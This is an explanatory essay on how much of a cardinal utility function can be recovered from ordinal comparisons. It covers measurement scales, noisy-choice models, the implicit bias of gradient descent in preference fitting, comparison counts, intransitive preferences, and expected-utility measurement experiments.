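# Learning cardinal utility from ordinal comparisons: what can be recovered, how many comparisons it takes, and what sets the scale

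## What an ordering says about a utility function, and what it leaves open

Learning cardinal utility from ordinal comparisons means working out how much better one option is than another from answers that show only which of the two is better. A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. An option can be anything that can be compared, such as a sum of money, a state of health or a chatbot's reply. Comparisons are easy to collect because most people can say which of two paintings they would rather own, while few can put a number on either. But many decisions, such as weighing a likely small gain against an unlikely large one or adding up benefits across many people, require estimating how large each gain is. Economists and psychologists have worked on this problem since the nineteenth century, and AI developers now face it when they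 train language models on human judgements of which response is better.

In an ordinal utility function, only the order of the numbers has meaning. In a cardinal one, it also makes sense to ask whether one difference is larger than another. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, classify scales by which changes to the numbers preserve everything the measurement established. Mohs hardness ranks minerals by which one scratches which, so any other numbers in the same order would do as well. Everyday temperature scales allow far fewer changes. Converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, by subtracting 32 and multiplying by 5/9, changes only the zero and the unit. If today's rise in temperature was twice yesterday's in Fahrenheit, it was also twice yesterday's in Celsius. Cardinal utility allows the same kind of change, called a positive affine transformation, which replaces u with a·u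 + b, where a > 0.

### Three options and two utility functions

Suppose someone prefers C to B, B to A, and C to A. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C reproduce all three preferences, but so do 0, 1 and 100. A utility function determines the preferences, since the person always prefers the option with higher utility. The inverse problem is to find which utility functions could have produced a given set of preferences. In this example, any utilities that increase from A to B to C could have.

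The choice of numbers matters once anyone does arithmetic with them. With the first set, the average of A and C is 1, which equals the utility of B. With the second, the average is 50. A planner who must either give everyone B or give half the people A and half C would be indifferent in the first case and have a clear preference in the second, even though the three comparisons have the same answers in both.

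If a utility function u fits a set of error-free comparisons among any number of options, then so does f(u) for any strictly increasing function f, because it puts every pair in the same order. Conversely, if u and v both fit the same complete ranking, then v is a strictly increasing function of u. The person is indifferent between options with equal u, so those options also have equal v, and an option with higher u is preferred, so it also has higher v. A complete, error-free ranking of sure options therefore determines utility only up to a strictly increasing transformation.

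Not every set of preferences has a utility function. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has none, because A's utility would have to be greater than itself. For infinite sets of options, Luce and Narens (1981), citing *Foundations of Measurement* by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971), state that order-preserving numbers exist exactly when the options form a total order with a finite or countable subset that is dense in it, roughly a list of landmarks fine enough to separate the rest. The economist Gerard Debreu proved in 1954 that a continuous utility function exists if the options also form a connected space and small enough changes in them never reverse a strict preference. Luce and Narens call ordinal scales "far too weak to be useful for measurement" because the derivative of a quantity changes when one set of order-preserving numbers is swapped for another.

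Economists met this as a problem about marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more of a good. Caldini (2023) recounts the history in *On the notion of measurable utility on a connected and separable topological space*. Jeremy Bentham and, later, William Stanley Jevons treated pleasure as a quantity one could add and subtract. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto showed that the theory of consumer demand could do without this. It needs only indifference curves, the sets of bundles between which a consumer is indifferent, and the rate at which the consumer would trade one good for another along such a curve. That rate is the same for every increasing transformation of utility. By 1950 ordinalism was the mainstream view. Maurice Allais was among those who objected. He argued that ordinal utility could not support the theory of risk and insurance, fiscal policy, income transfers, social welfare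 or cooperative games. The ordinalists had a good argument about demand, but it does not carry over to questions that require weighing one gain against another.

### Unlimited data and finite data

Economists say that a kind of data identifies a utility function up to a transformation if unlimited data of that kind would determine everything about the function except that transformation. Identification therefore depends on what one asks and what one assumes about the person answering, not on how many answers one collects. Alt (1936), in *Über die Meßbarkeit des Nutzens* ("On the measurability of utility"), made this point about trade. If an observer watches someone swap bundles of goods and looks for a function whose value never falls in a swap, a great many functions will fit, however many swaps the observer records.

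Repeating a comparison reduces estimation error. If a person who sometimes wavers picks B over A in 70 of 100 repetitions, the true rate could easily lie anywhere from about 61 to 79 percent, and ten thousand repetitions would shrink the margin to about one point either way. But if the person answers the same way every time, repetition doesn't narrow the gap between 2 and 100 in the example above, and any narrow error bar around C's utility comes from an assumption.

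*Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?* (Whitmeyer, 2024) formalises the idea in a richer setting. An observer knows how a decision-maker ranks various experiments, meaning sources of information about an uncertain state of the world, and wants to recover her value function V, which gives the expected utility of her best action at each belief. The data identify V if V fits them and any other function that fits differs from V only by a term that affects no decision. Whitmeyer proves that a finite list of rankings can reveal which actions are ever best and at which beliefs, but that no list identifies V itself, because any positive multiple of V fits the same list. Adding a few statements of the form "this experiment is worth so many units more than that one" is enough to identify V. The proof that rankings fall short relies only on the choice of unit, which a cardinal scale leaves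 open anyway. The rankings reveal this much because the observer also knows that the decision-maker maximises expected utility, and a bare ranking of three sure options does not include that information.

### Comparing differences

Some people think they can judge how strong their preferences are as well as rank their options. The Mises Institute's *Utility Theory* recounts that the economist Lionel Robbins, while defending ordinalism, admitted that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings. If that judgement is meaningful, it recovers some of the information about scale that an ordering leaves out.

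How much of the utility function can be recovered depends on the options. We can ask the person above whether the step from A to B is larger than, smaller than or equal to the step from B to C. The answer distinguishes utilities of 0, 1, 2, where the steps are equal, from 0, 1, 100, where the second step is larger. It does not distinguish 0, 1, 100 from 0, 1, 3, because the second step is larger in both. Setting A to 0 and C to 1 fixes the arbitrary zero and unit. B is then exactly one half if the steps are equal, but can be anywhere between 0 and one half if the second step is larger.

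Adding a fourth option does not solve this problem. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and the numbers 1, 2, 5, 15. Both sets put the six differences between options in the same order, but no change of zero and unit turns one set into the other. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the third option lies at 0.43 in the first set and 0.29 in the second. On that scale, the same ordering allows the third option any value between 0 and one half, and the second any value between 0 and half of the third's. Suppes and Zinnes call such scales hyperordinal, a type between ordinal and cardinal. On a finite set, an occasional tie between two differences helps a great deal because it gives an equation rather than an inequality.

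If the set of options is rich enough, rankings can determine a utility function up to the choice of zero and unit. Oskar Lange, whose work in the 1930s started the modern discussion, showed that if a differentiable utility function fits both the ranking of options and the ranking of differences, the only other functions that fit are its positive affine transformations. He left open when such a function exists, and Alt supplied seven conditions under which it does. The person can rank any two bundles of goods and any two transitions from one bundle to another, and both rankings are consistent. Bundle x is preferred to y exactly when moving from some third bundle to x is a bigger gain than moving from it to y. Larger steps taken in succession add up to a larger total. Rankings are preserved in the limit of a sequence of bundles. A chain of equal steps eventually passes any given bundle.

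The proof constructs the scale. We choose two bundles, one better than the other, and assign them the values 0 and 1. Because the goods are divisible and the rankings continuous, some bundle lies halfway between them, meaning that the step up to it equals the step up from it. We assign that bundle ½. Halving again gives ¼ and ¾, and so on, and further equal steps extend the scale above 1 and below 0 where there are bundles at those levels. Any other bundle either matches one of these marks or falls between two neighbours. After ten halvings the neighbours are 1/1024 apart, and further halvings narrow the bundle's value to a single point. If a second function g also fits both rankings, then once it is rescaled to match the first function, f, at 0 and 1, the two must agree on all the midpoints, which gives g = a·f + b.

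Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, reach the same conclusion from eleven axioms, one of which requires a midpoint between any two options. They add in a footnote that a set of six items cannot satisfy their axioms, though more items would presumably come closer. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley later gave a shorter list of axioms for options that lie along an interval of numbers, and Caldini extends his theorem to any connected and separable set, meaning one that has no gaps and that a countable list of its members can approximate. All these theorems depend on a supply of intermediate options that four health states or six paintings do not provide.

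Another question is whether anyone can observe a ranking of differences. Alt thought willingness to trade was a sound test of preferences between bundles. He said that whether preferences between transitions could be observed was the core question and still open, but he had well-founded hopes of a positive answer soon. More than eighty years later, Caldini writes that it is still not known whether such rankings can be observed and reproduced.

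### Where a scale can come from

The alternative is to infer differences in preference from choices. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) see this as the distinctive position of the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who took utility to represent differences in preference but still wanted to tie it to what people choose. Debreu had a similar programme. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, first published in 1960, Debreu (1983) finds cardinal utility when the options are random, when the act of choosing is random, and when the options have independent parts. Direct questions about strength of preference are a fourth source of a scale, and the three options A, B and C are enough to show how each source works.

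Choices involving risk can reveal more than an ordering of outcomes. Someone who maximises expected utility and is offered either B for certain or a coin toss between A and C will be indifferent if the utilities of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, but will take the coin toss if they are 0, 1 and 100. Suppes and Winet turn this into a general test of utility differences, using an event that the person thinks is as likely as not. One gamble pays x if the event happens and w if not, and the other pays z if it happens and y if not. The person should choose the second gamble exactly when the difference in utility between x and y is smaller than the difference between z and w. The person still only chooses between two options, but the probabilities make the choice depend on the sizes of utility differences. The expected utility theorem gives the conditions under which such choices determine utility up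 to the choice of zero and unit.

The form of the model is a less obvious source. Suppes and Winet imagine a woman who owns none of six household appliances. The experimenter gives her a toaster and a waxer, then lets her swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which swap is the larger improvement, but it is also only a preference between two pairs, waffle iron with waxer and toaster with blender. An ordinal comparison of pairs becomes a comparison of differences if we assume that the utility of a pair is the sum of the utilities of its parts. This assumption can fail, since a blender is worth less to someone who already has a mixer. Suppes and Winet knew this and regarded the experiment as a way to test the assumption. In the small example, if utilities add, A and C together are exactly as good as two Bs under 0, 1, 2, and far better under 0,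 1, 100.

Direct questions can be about feelings or about money. For welfare economics, Suppes and Winet saw "little reason to be ashamed of direct appeals to introspection". They also proposed asking what someone would pay to replace y with x, and what they would pay to replace v with u, and taking the larger payment as the sign of the larger difference in utility. This requires payment to rise with the difference, though not necessarily in proportion. Without proportionality, the payments only put the differences in order, which on a small set of options leaves the ranges described above.

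### Two formulas for noisy choices

Noise, the remaining source, needs a little more apparatus. People asked the same question twice do not always give the same answer, and they waver more between options that are close. A random utility model takes each choice to follow utility plus random noise. The win probability of x over y, meaning the chance that the person picks x when the question comes up again, then depends on the difference in utility:

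P(x over y) = F(u(x) − u(y))

F is the link function, an increasing curve that turns a difference into a probability. At a difference of zero it gives one half.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed normally distributed noise in 1927. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, set out his model, in which

P(x over y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. In general σ can vary from pair to pair. The simplest version holds it constant, and it then serves as the unit of utility.

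The Bradley–Terry model starts from a positive strength v for each option. Suppes and Zinnes write it as

P(x over y) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y))

Setting v = e^u turns this into 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))), so the link function is the logistic curve. Multiplying every v by the same positive number adds a constant to every u and leaves the probability unchanged.

The two curves nearly agree in the middle but differ at the ends. If x beats y 75 percent of the time and y beats z 75 percent of the time, x beats z 90 percent of the time under the Bradley–Terry model and 91 percent under the Thurstone model with constant σ. If both probabilities are 99 percent instead, z beats x about once in 9,800 comparisons under the first model and about once in 600,000 under the second. Few data sets are large enough to distinguish these rates, so when utilities are far apart, the estimated distance between them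 depends heavily on the choice of curve. Some tables of win probabilities fit neither model. For example, no utilities in either model can make x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, each 75 percent of the time.

If the link function is known, win probabilities determine differences in utility, but the unit means little unless the spread of the noise stays constant. Luce and Suppes report a related task in which people identify which of several stimuli they have just seen or heard. The estimated spread of the noise was about three times as large with seven possible stimuli as with two, so it depended on what else might have appeared. Recovering differences also requires some noise in the answers. A person who always makes the same choice from each pair has win probabilities of 0 and 1, which no finite difference in utility produces under either curve. That person's fitted utilities can grow without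 limit, and the answers determine only their order.

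## A neural network that sorts a list

If a person always answers the same comparison the same way, their answers determine only an order, but a program that fits utilities to those answers still has to output numbers. *Inferring utility functions from locally non-transitive preferences*, a forum post by Jan, a doctoral student in computational neuroscience, examines which numbers come out. The textbook way to construct a utility function is to list every outcome, sort the outcomes from worst to best, and then find, for each one in between, the gamble between the worst and the best that is exactly as good. Jan doubted that anyone would have the patience to find all these gambles and tried training a network on comparisons alone.

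The options were numbered items with no content. Each had its own direction in a high-dimensional space, at right angles to all the others, so nothing in the input marked two items as similar. A multilayer perceptron, a simple network of stacked layers, turned each item into one number, u. For every comparison the training procedure computed a loss,

log(1 + e^−(u(better) − u(worse)))

This is the logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the observed answer. It is small when the better item's score is far above the worse one's. Training changes the network's weights in many small steps, each reducing the loss.

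When the answers had no errors, the loss was close to zero after 20,000 steps. After 250,000 steps, the fitted utilities rose by roughly the same amount from each item to the next, so a plot of them is close to a straight line. The items had only an order, so this even spacing came from the fitting procedure and doesn't show that the items are evenly spaced in value.

### Why the steps come out equal

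The simplest model to analyse is a free table, which has one adjustable number per option and no network. When a reader asked why the experiment had not used one, Jan agreed that a network was overkill for sorting a list. The experiment used a network because AI developers learn preferences with networks, and because a network can exploit similarities between new items and old ones. These items had no such similarities, so a table is a reasonable substitute.

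Utilities fitted to error-free answers can grow without limit, because doubling all the numbers in a correctly ordered table always lowers the loss. For example, suppose the utilities of three options, A, B and C, all start at zero. Gradient descent repeatedly moves them a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gaps between neighbours are about 6.9 after 10,000 steps and 11.5 after a million. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that B beats A rises from 99.9 to 99.999 percent between those two points, even though no new answers have been added. Jan rescaled the plotted utilities to run from 0 to 1, which hides this growth.

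Although the numbers keep growing, their proportions settle down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where they settle for linear models, of which a free table is one. Data are separable if some setting of the model reproduces every answer. On separable data with a small enough learning rate, the weights after t steps are

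w(t) = ŵ · log t + a remainder that grows far more slowly, if at all

Here ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, the setting with the smallest sum of squares among all those that get every comparison right by at least 1. The loss on a comparison shrinks exponentially as its gap widens, so late in training almost all of the gradient comes from the comparisons with the narrowest gaps. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that the proportions converge to the same values for any constant learning rate, even one so large that the loss jumps up and down during training.

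For a table of n options in a known order, we can find ŵ by hand. The task is to minimise u₁² + … + uₙ² while keeping every step between neighbours at least 1. Comparisons between more distant options then take care of themselves. Shifting the whole list changes no gap, and the sum of squares is smallest when the numbers add up to zero. Now suppose one step is longer than 1. The numbers above it are the largest in a list that adds up to zero, so their own sum is positive. Sliding them all down by a small amount therefore lowers the sum of squares, and it breaks no condition as long as the step stays at least 1. A list with a step longer than 1 can't be the minimum, so every step is exactly 1:

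uᵢ = i − (n + 1)/2

The true utilities appear nowhere in this argument, so gradient descent fits equal steps whether they are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 1, 100.

With more than three options the steps are only roughly equal at any finite time. For a table that starts near zero, the formula that Soudry and colleagues give for the remainder implies that the k-th step from the bottom is close to

ln(2ηt / (k(n − k)))

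after t steps at learning rate η. With ten options, a rate of 0.1 and 250,000 steps, the two outermost steps are about 8.6 and the middle one about 7.6, a difference of 13 percent. Training a million times longer would reduce the difference to about 5 percent. The proportions converge very slowly, at a rate of 1/log t, while the loss itself falls like 1/t and looks finished long before.

The same growth occurs in ordinary networks. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier whose last layer of weights grew in size from 13.6 after 50 passes through the data to 27.5 after 4,000. The error rate on new images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent over that time, but the loss on them more than doubled because the network became more confident about the images it still got wrong. A preference model with growing utilities would have the same problem with any new comparison it gets backwards.

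Developers often stop the growth by adding a penalty on large weights. The penalty then sets the scale. If we add λ/2 times the sum of squared utilities to the total loss for A, B and C, the steps are equal, at about 3.4 each for λ = 0.01 and 7.2 each for λ = 0.0001.

### Other optimisers

Most networks are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. In a test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam had not reached the maximum-margin solution after two million passes through a small data set, while gradient descent had approached it. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) explains this difference by analysing which margin each method maximises. For Adam, the size of the weights is measured by the largest weight, while for gradient descent it is measured by the sum of squares.

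For a fully ordered free table, this makes no difference. If every step is at least 1, the list spans at least n − 1, so its largest number, ignoring signs, is at least (n − 1)/2. Only equal steps of 1, centred on zero, reach that minimum. When comparisons are incomplete, it can make a difference. Suppose a person ranks A below B and B below C, and the only other answer is that D is better than A. The sum-of-squares solution puts A, B and C at −1, 0 and 1, and D at 0, level with B. Under the largest-weight measure, D can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so how good it appears to be depends on the optimiser and its settings.

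Those settings can change which solution Adam approaches. Adam uses a small constant ε, commonly 10⁻⁸, to prevent division by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) show in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that for small ε the fit first comes close to the largest-weight solution and then drifts towards the sum-of-squares one. If the learning rate shrinks like 1/√t, Adam begins to move like gradient descent after a time that grows as the square of log(1/ε), but the fit changes noticeably only after a time that grows as a power of 1/ε, which few training runs would reach. Batching can also change the outcome. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam reaches the sum-of-squares solution when it processes one example at a time.

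In deep networks, there may be no fixed rule for the outcome of training. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) studied Adam with constant or slowly falling learning rates and proved that, for deep linear networks, no single convex measure of size, including any squared norm, predicts where training ends. In the simplest such networks, changing only the starting weights changes the limit. With a constant rate, this applies to networks of more than two layers. Each run still maximises a margin, but which margin depends on the run's history. For a table, which has one free number per item, the theory predicts the roughly straight line seen in the list experiment. No theorem guarantees that line for a perceptron with several layers, where [the output depends on shared weights](#).

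### Random errors

The previous section explained that noise can make cardinal utility recoverable, but mistakes in the answers may not make the scale recoverable here. Jan ran a version in which each answer had a 10 percent chance of being reversed, and the network still recovered the right order. A sorting algorithm that treats every answer as correct can fail under the same conditions, because one early wrong answer can put an item in the wrong half of the list permanently.

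The errors also give the loss a finite minimum, because very large gaps now incur a heavy loss on every reversed answer. But they carry no information about the true gaps. Suppose a person compares A, B and C many times, each pair equally often, and errs 10 percent of the time on every pair. B beats A, C beats B and C beats A, each in 90 percent of trials. The best Bradley–Terry fit matches each option's expected number of wins to its actual number. By symmetry both steps have the same length d, and for option C the condition is

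F(d) + F(2d) = 0.9 + 0.9

where F is the logistic curve. The solution is d ≈ 1.63, whether the true utilities are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 1, 100. An error rate of 1 percent would give steps of 3.91, and a rate of 20 percent steps of 0.97. The fitted unit measures how careless the person is.

The model doesn't fit these answers well. It predicts that C beats B 84 percent of the time and A 96 percent of the time, but both rates are 90 percent. With enough repetitions, an analyst could notice the mismatch and conclude that the errors don't depend on the distance between options. With four options and the same 10 percent error rate, the fitted steps are 1.35, 1.19 and 1.35, and the slightly shorter middle step again comes from the formula. Errors help set the scale only if they become rarer as the utility gap widens.

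### How many comparisons a sorted list takes

Jan estimated that sorting 1,000 outcomes could take as few as 3,000 comparisons, or an afternoon's work, and that sorting 100,000 outcomes could take about 500,000. These figures match N log N with base-10 logarithms, but the base should be 2 because each comparison has two possible answers.

A thousand options can be ordered in 1000! ways, a number with 2,568 digits. Each comparison splits the orders that are still possible into two groups, and in the worst case the larger group remains. No method can therefore guarantee the right order with fewer than log₂(1000!) comparisons, or about 8,530. Three thousand comparisons can distinguish at most 2³⁰⁰⁰ orders, a number with 904 digits. At five seconds each, 8,530 comparisons take about twelve hours, compared with about four hours for 3,000. For 100,000 options, the minimum is about 1.5 million comparisons.

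Simple methods come close to this bound. One is to keep a sorted list and place each new option by comparing it with the middle item, then with the middle item of the remaining half, and so on. For 1,000 options this takes at most 8,977 comparisons. It works because each comparison depends on the results of earlier ones.

If someone picks the pairs at random in advance, finding the full order takes far more comparisons. Two neighbours in the true order can swap places without contradicting any other comparison, so the sample must include all 999 neighbouring pairs. To have an even chance of including them all, a random sample needs about 499,150 of the 499,500 possible pairs. Someone who already knows the order can confirm it with just the 999 neighbouring comparisons. For a rough ranking, far fewer random pairs are enough, because most pairs whose order remains unknown are close in rank.

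Missing answers also affect the fitted scale. Suppose that, of four options, A is worst and D is best, and nobody has compared B with C. The maximum-margin solution puts A at −1, B and C at 0, and D at 1. A reader can't tell from these utilities whether B and C were judged equal or never compared.

Errors increase the number of comparisons needed. If each answer is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, it carries at most about 0.53 bits of information instead of one. Finding the order of 1,000 options with near certainty then takes at least about 16,000 answers. All these counts are for finding only the order of the options.

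### Preferences that go round in a circle

In some of the post's runs, the preferences followed a complete order except for a loop that included items 3 and 4, or items 3 and 7. The network still produced a reasonable-looking utility function, but it placed the items near the loop closer together. No utility function can fit a loop, so any method needs a way to choose which answers not to fit.

One way to decide is the Hodge decomposition, which starts from a number for each pair that measures how strongly the person prefers one option to the other. Suppose the person prefers B to A by 3, C to B by 2 and C to A by 2. Going from A to B to C gains 5, and returning from C to A loses only 2, so the full circle gains 3. No utility function allows this, because the utility of A must be the same at the start and end of the circle. The decomposition spreads the surplus evenly over the three pairs,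 1 for each, and removes it. This leaves gains of 2 from A to B, 1 from B to C and 3 from A to C, which the utilities 0, 2 and 3 reproduce exactly.

With more options, the method chooses the utilities that minimize the sum of squared errors between their differences and the given strengths. What remains is purely circular, meaning that the preferences flowing into each option balance those flowing out. The utilities are unique, apart from the choice of zero, as long as a chain of comparisons links every pair of options. Computing them only requires solving linear equations. If the data include every pair, an option's utility is its average advantage over all the options, counting zero for itself.

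The decomposition needs strengths as input, and ordinal comparisons don't provide them. The usual substitute is to count every preference as 1. Someone who consistently ranks C above B above A then appears to gain 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C, and 1 from A to C. Because the first two gains add up to 2 rather than 1, the method finds a circular part of one third on each pair, even though the answers are consistent. The utilities are again equally spaced, two thirds apart.

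If the person answers every question many times, the logarithm of the odds is a better measure of strength. When the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, these log-odds are differences in utility and the circular part is zero. In the example with 10 percent errors on every pair, the method gives steps of 1.46, compared with 1.63 from the Bradley–Terry fit. Within each method the steps are all the same size, and that size gives no information about the true gaps.

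Another approach is to find the order that contradicts the fewest of the person's answers. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) estimates a preference in this way, by minimising its Kemeny distance from the observed choices, which is roughly the number of disagreements. Assuming the person has a consistent preference, the paper proves that the estimate converges on it as data accumulate, under a condition that rules out broad regions of indifference.

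Minimising reversals is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and there may be more than one answer. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing any one of the three preferences gives a consistent order, each with a different option on top. *Turning some inconsistent preferences into consistent ones* reports the same ambiguity with an algorithm that edits a set of preferences until it is consistent. The algorithm often found several equally good repairs. The Hodge decomposition instead gives A, B and C equal utilities, which avoids an arbitrary choice of winner but discards every preference in the loop.

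The measured gap between two options can depend heavily on the method. Suppose a person comparing ten options always prefers the higher-numbered one, except that they prefer option 3 to option 7. Without that exception, the gap between options 3 and 7 would be four of nine equal steps, or 44 percent of the scale. The fewest-reversals method reverses the one exception, so the gap is still 44 percent. The Hodge decomposition, counting each preference as 1, gives option 3 the same score as option 4 and option 7 the same score as option 6, which reduces the gap to 22 percent.

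The logistic loss compresses the loop much more. Options 3 to 7 now form a loop, so no table can get all their comparisons right, and the gaps between them have finite best values. Options 3 and 4 settle about 1.0 below option 5, and options 6 and 7 about 1.0 above it. The comparisons outside the loop are still consistent, so the other five gaps keep growing with training time. When each of those gaps has reached 8, options 3 to 7 span only 5 percent of the scale, and their share approaches zero with further training. If these utilities were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a plot would show the five options bunched together, much as in the experiment, and how tightly would depend on when training stopped.

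### Are options in a loop close in value?

Jan suggested that the squeezing might be informative. If a person can't reliably tell items 3 and 4 apart, perhaps the items have similar utilities, and confusion between similar options could be used instead of the step with the gambles. This is reasonable when loops come from wavering between close options. A person who is nearly indifferent among three options and answers each question once will produce a loop about a quarter of the time by chance.

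But a loop can also come from a firm rule. For example, someone choosing between jobs that pay £50,000, £53,000 and £56,000, with commutes of 10, 30 and 50 minutes, might take the higher pay if the difference is at least £5,000 and the shorter commute otherwise. This person always prefers the first job to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If the jobs were equal in value, adding £100 to the second job's pay should make it better than the first. But this person would still choose the first, because the £3,100 difference is below £5,000. The Hodge decomposition assigns the jobs equal utilities, so it would predict the wrong choice.

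*Identifying nontransitive preferences* tries to separate the two kinds of loop using how long people take to answer as well as how often they choose each option. In the two data sets it examines, a substantial share of the violations of transitivity reflect genuine preferences, and no model with consistent preferences and noisy choices can account for them. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Lun Chau et al., 2022) also concludes from experiments on real data that preferences no single ranking can capture are very common. So when a fitted scale places options close together, that is weak evidence that they are close in value. Repeating the questions would help, because a nearly indifferent person's answers should vary and the job-seeker's should not.

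Another approach is to leave the doubtful pairs unranked. *The transitive core* (Nishimura 2018) proposes a rule for inferring someone's true preferences when mistakes have made their observed choices inconsistent. The rule ranks x above y only if every option that beats x also beats y, and x beats every option that y beats. In the list of ten, this keeps 4 below 5 and 5 below 6, along with the order of everything outside the loop. It does not rank options 3 and 7 against each other or against the three options between them. No single utility function can represent that result, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

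## Choices between gambles

Jan's list experiment skipped the search for gambles, the only step of the textbook method that sets the distances between options. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how much this step adds. Some of the options in their method are lotteries, which yield other options with stated probabilities.

### The expected utility theorem

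Textbooks usually state the theorem with four axioms about one person's preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if the person prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if the person prefers L to M, they also prefer a p chance of L to a p chance of M when both come with the same N otherwise. The same holds for indifference.

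Moscati points out in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that the axioms also have less obvious requirements. The person must understand awkward probabilities such as 16.67 percent, not distort them, and get no pleasure or pain from gambling itself.

The proof builds the scale out of probabilities. Take a best and a worst option. By independence, a higher chance of the best is always an improvement. By continuity, every option x in between is exactly as good as some gamble that gives the best with probability p and the worst otherwise, and only one p will do. Call that probability u(x). Now consider a lottery that yields x with probability r and y otherwise. Independence lets us replace x and y by their matching gambles, which leaves a single gamble with a chance of the best equal to

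r·u(x) + (1 − r)·u(y)

This is the expected value of u, so the person ranks all lotteries by expected utility. If the expected value of another function v also ranks them correctly, v must satisfy the same indifferences, so v(x) = u(x)·v(best) + (1 − u(x))·v(worst). This equals a·u(x) + b, with a = v(best) − v(worst) and b = v(worst), so the person's choices determine u except for its zero and unit.

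### What the standard gamble costs

The proof also provides a method for measuring utility, known as the standard gamble. Suppose someone is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 45 percent chance of the worst option, A, and a 55 percent chance of the best, C. If A has utility 0 and C has utility 1, the utility of B is 0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 1 = 0.55. If A, B and C instead had utilities 0, 1 and 100, as in the earlier example, the person would be indifferent when the gamble gave a 1 percent chance of C.

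The analyst can estimate this probability from a series of choices, without asking the person to name it. The analyst first offers B against a 50 percent chance of C, then against 75 percent if the person keeps B or 25 percent if they gamble, and continues halving the interval. If B's true utility is 0.55, the person keeps B at 50 percent, gambles at 75, 62.5 and 56.25, keeps B at about 53.1 and 54.7, and gambles at about 55.5. These seven answers place B's utility between about 0.547 and 0.555, an interval of width 1/128.

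For 1,000 options, the analyst first finds the best and the worst. Comparing the options in pairs takes 500 questions. Finding the best of the 500 winners takes 499 more, and finding the worst of the 500 losers another 499, for 1,498 in all. Seven questions for each of the other 998 options add 6,986. The total of 8,484 is slightly below the 8,530 or so needed to guarantee a full sort, because the method leaves close options unranked. With 128 intervals, there are about eight options per interval on average, but the options may be spread very unevenly. If the worst option is a catastrophe and the rest are ordinary, nearly all of them may land in the top interval, and the analyst would do better to choose a milder option as the lower anchor.

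These counts assume error-free answers. If each answer had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, all seven answers in a run would be correct only 48 percent of the time. A mistake on the first question can misplace an option by up to half the scale.

The standard gamble also allows a test, because utilities found from some choices predict others. In Moscati's example, someone finds $600 exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of $1,000 and a 40 percent chance of $500. With $500 at 0 and $1,000 at 1, $600 has utility 0.6. If the same person finds $1,000 as good as a 20 percent chance of $10,000, with $500 otherwise, then $10,000 has utility 5. The person should therefore be indifferent between $600 and a 12 percent chance of $10,000, with $500 otherwise, because 0.12 × 5 = 0.6. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed this kind of check in 1948, and researchers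 have since put lottery questions to language models for a similar purpose.

### Dice at Harvard

*An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951) describes the first published experiment to measure utility from real gambles. Between February and May 1949, ten Harvard students and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen played a dice game, starting each session with a dollar. A card showed a poker hand. The player could refuse the bet or roll five dice, winning a stated sum if the roll beat the hand and losing 5 cents otherwise. The sums ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07, and the players knew the odds.

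Mosteller and Nogee gave refusing a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents a utility of −1. A player with winning probability p is then indifferent when p·u(M) − (1 − p) = 0, so the prize M has utility

u(M) = (1 − p) / p

Each of the seven hands fixed a level of utility, and the experimenters looked for the sum of money that reached it. A hand that the player beats one time in six gives a utility of 5, and the hardest hand, which the player beats 0.98 percent of the time, gives 101. The experimenters varied the money and kept the odds fixed because people know money better than probabilities. Players did not always respond to the same offer in the same way, so the experimenters repeated the offers and counted a player as indifferent at the sum the player accepted half the time.

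This worked for fourteen of the fifteen players, but the other, a student, was too erratic. The students' curves tended to flatten as the sums grew, while the guardsmen's tended to steepen. The Harvard Crimson reported that the students insisted on fair odds and the guardsmen would bet without them. The experimenters then used the curves to predict choices in a harder game with two hands and two prizes. They judged the predictions "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct".

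Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, objected that putting numbers into the formula does not show that the differences between them mean anything. If four options really have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the person should be indifferent between a coin toss between the first and last and one between the middle two. The dice experiment did not test this systematically. Nearly every choice in it was also between gambling and not gambling, so a taste for gambling itself would distort the curve.

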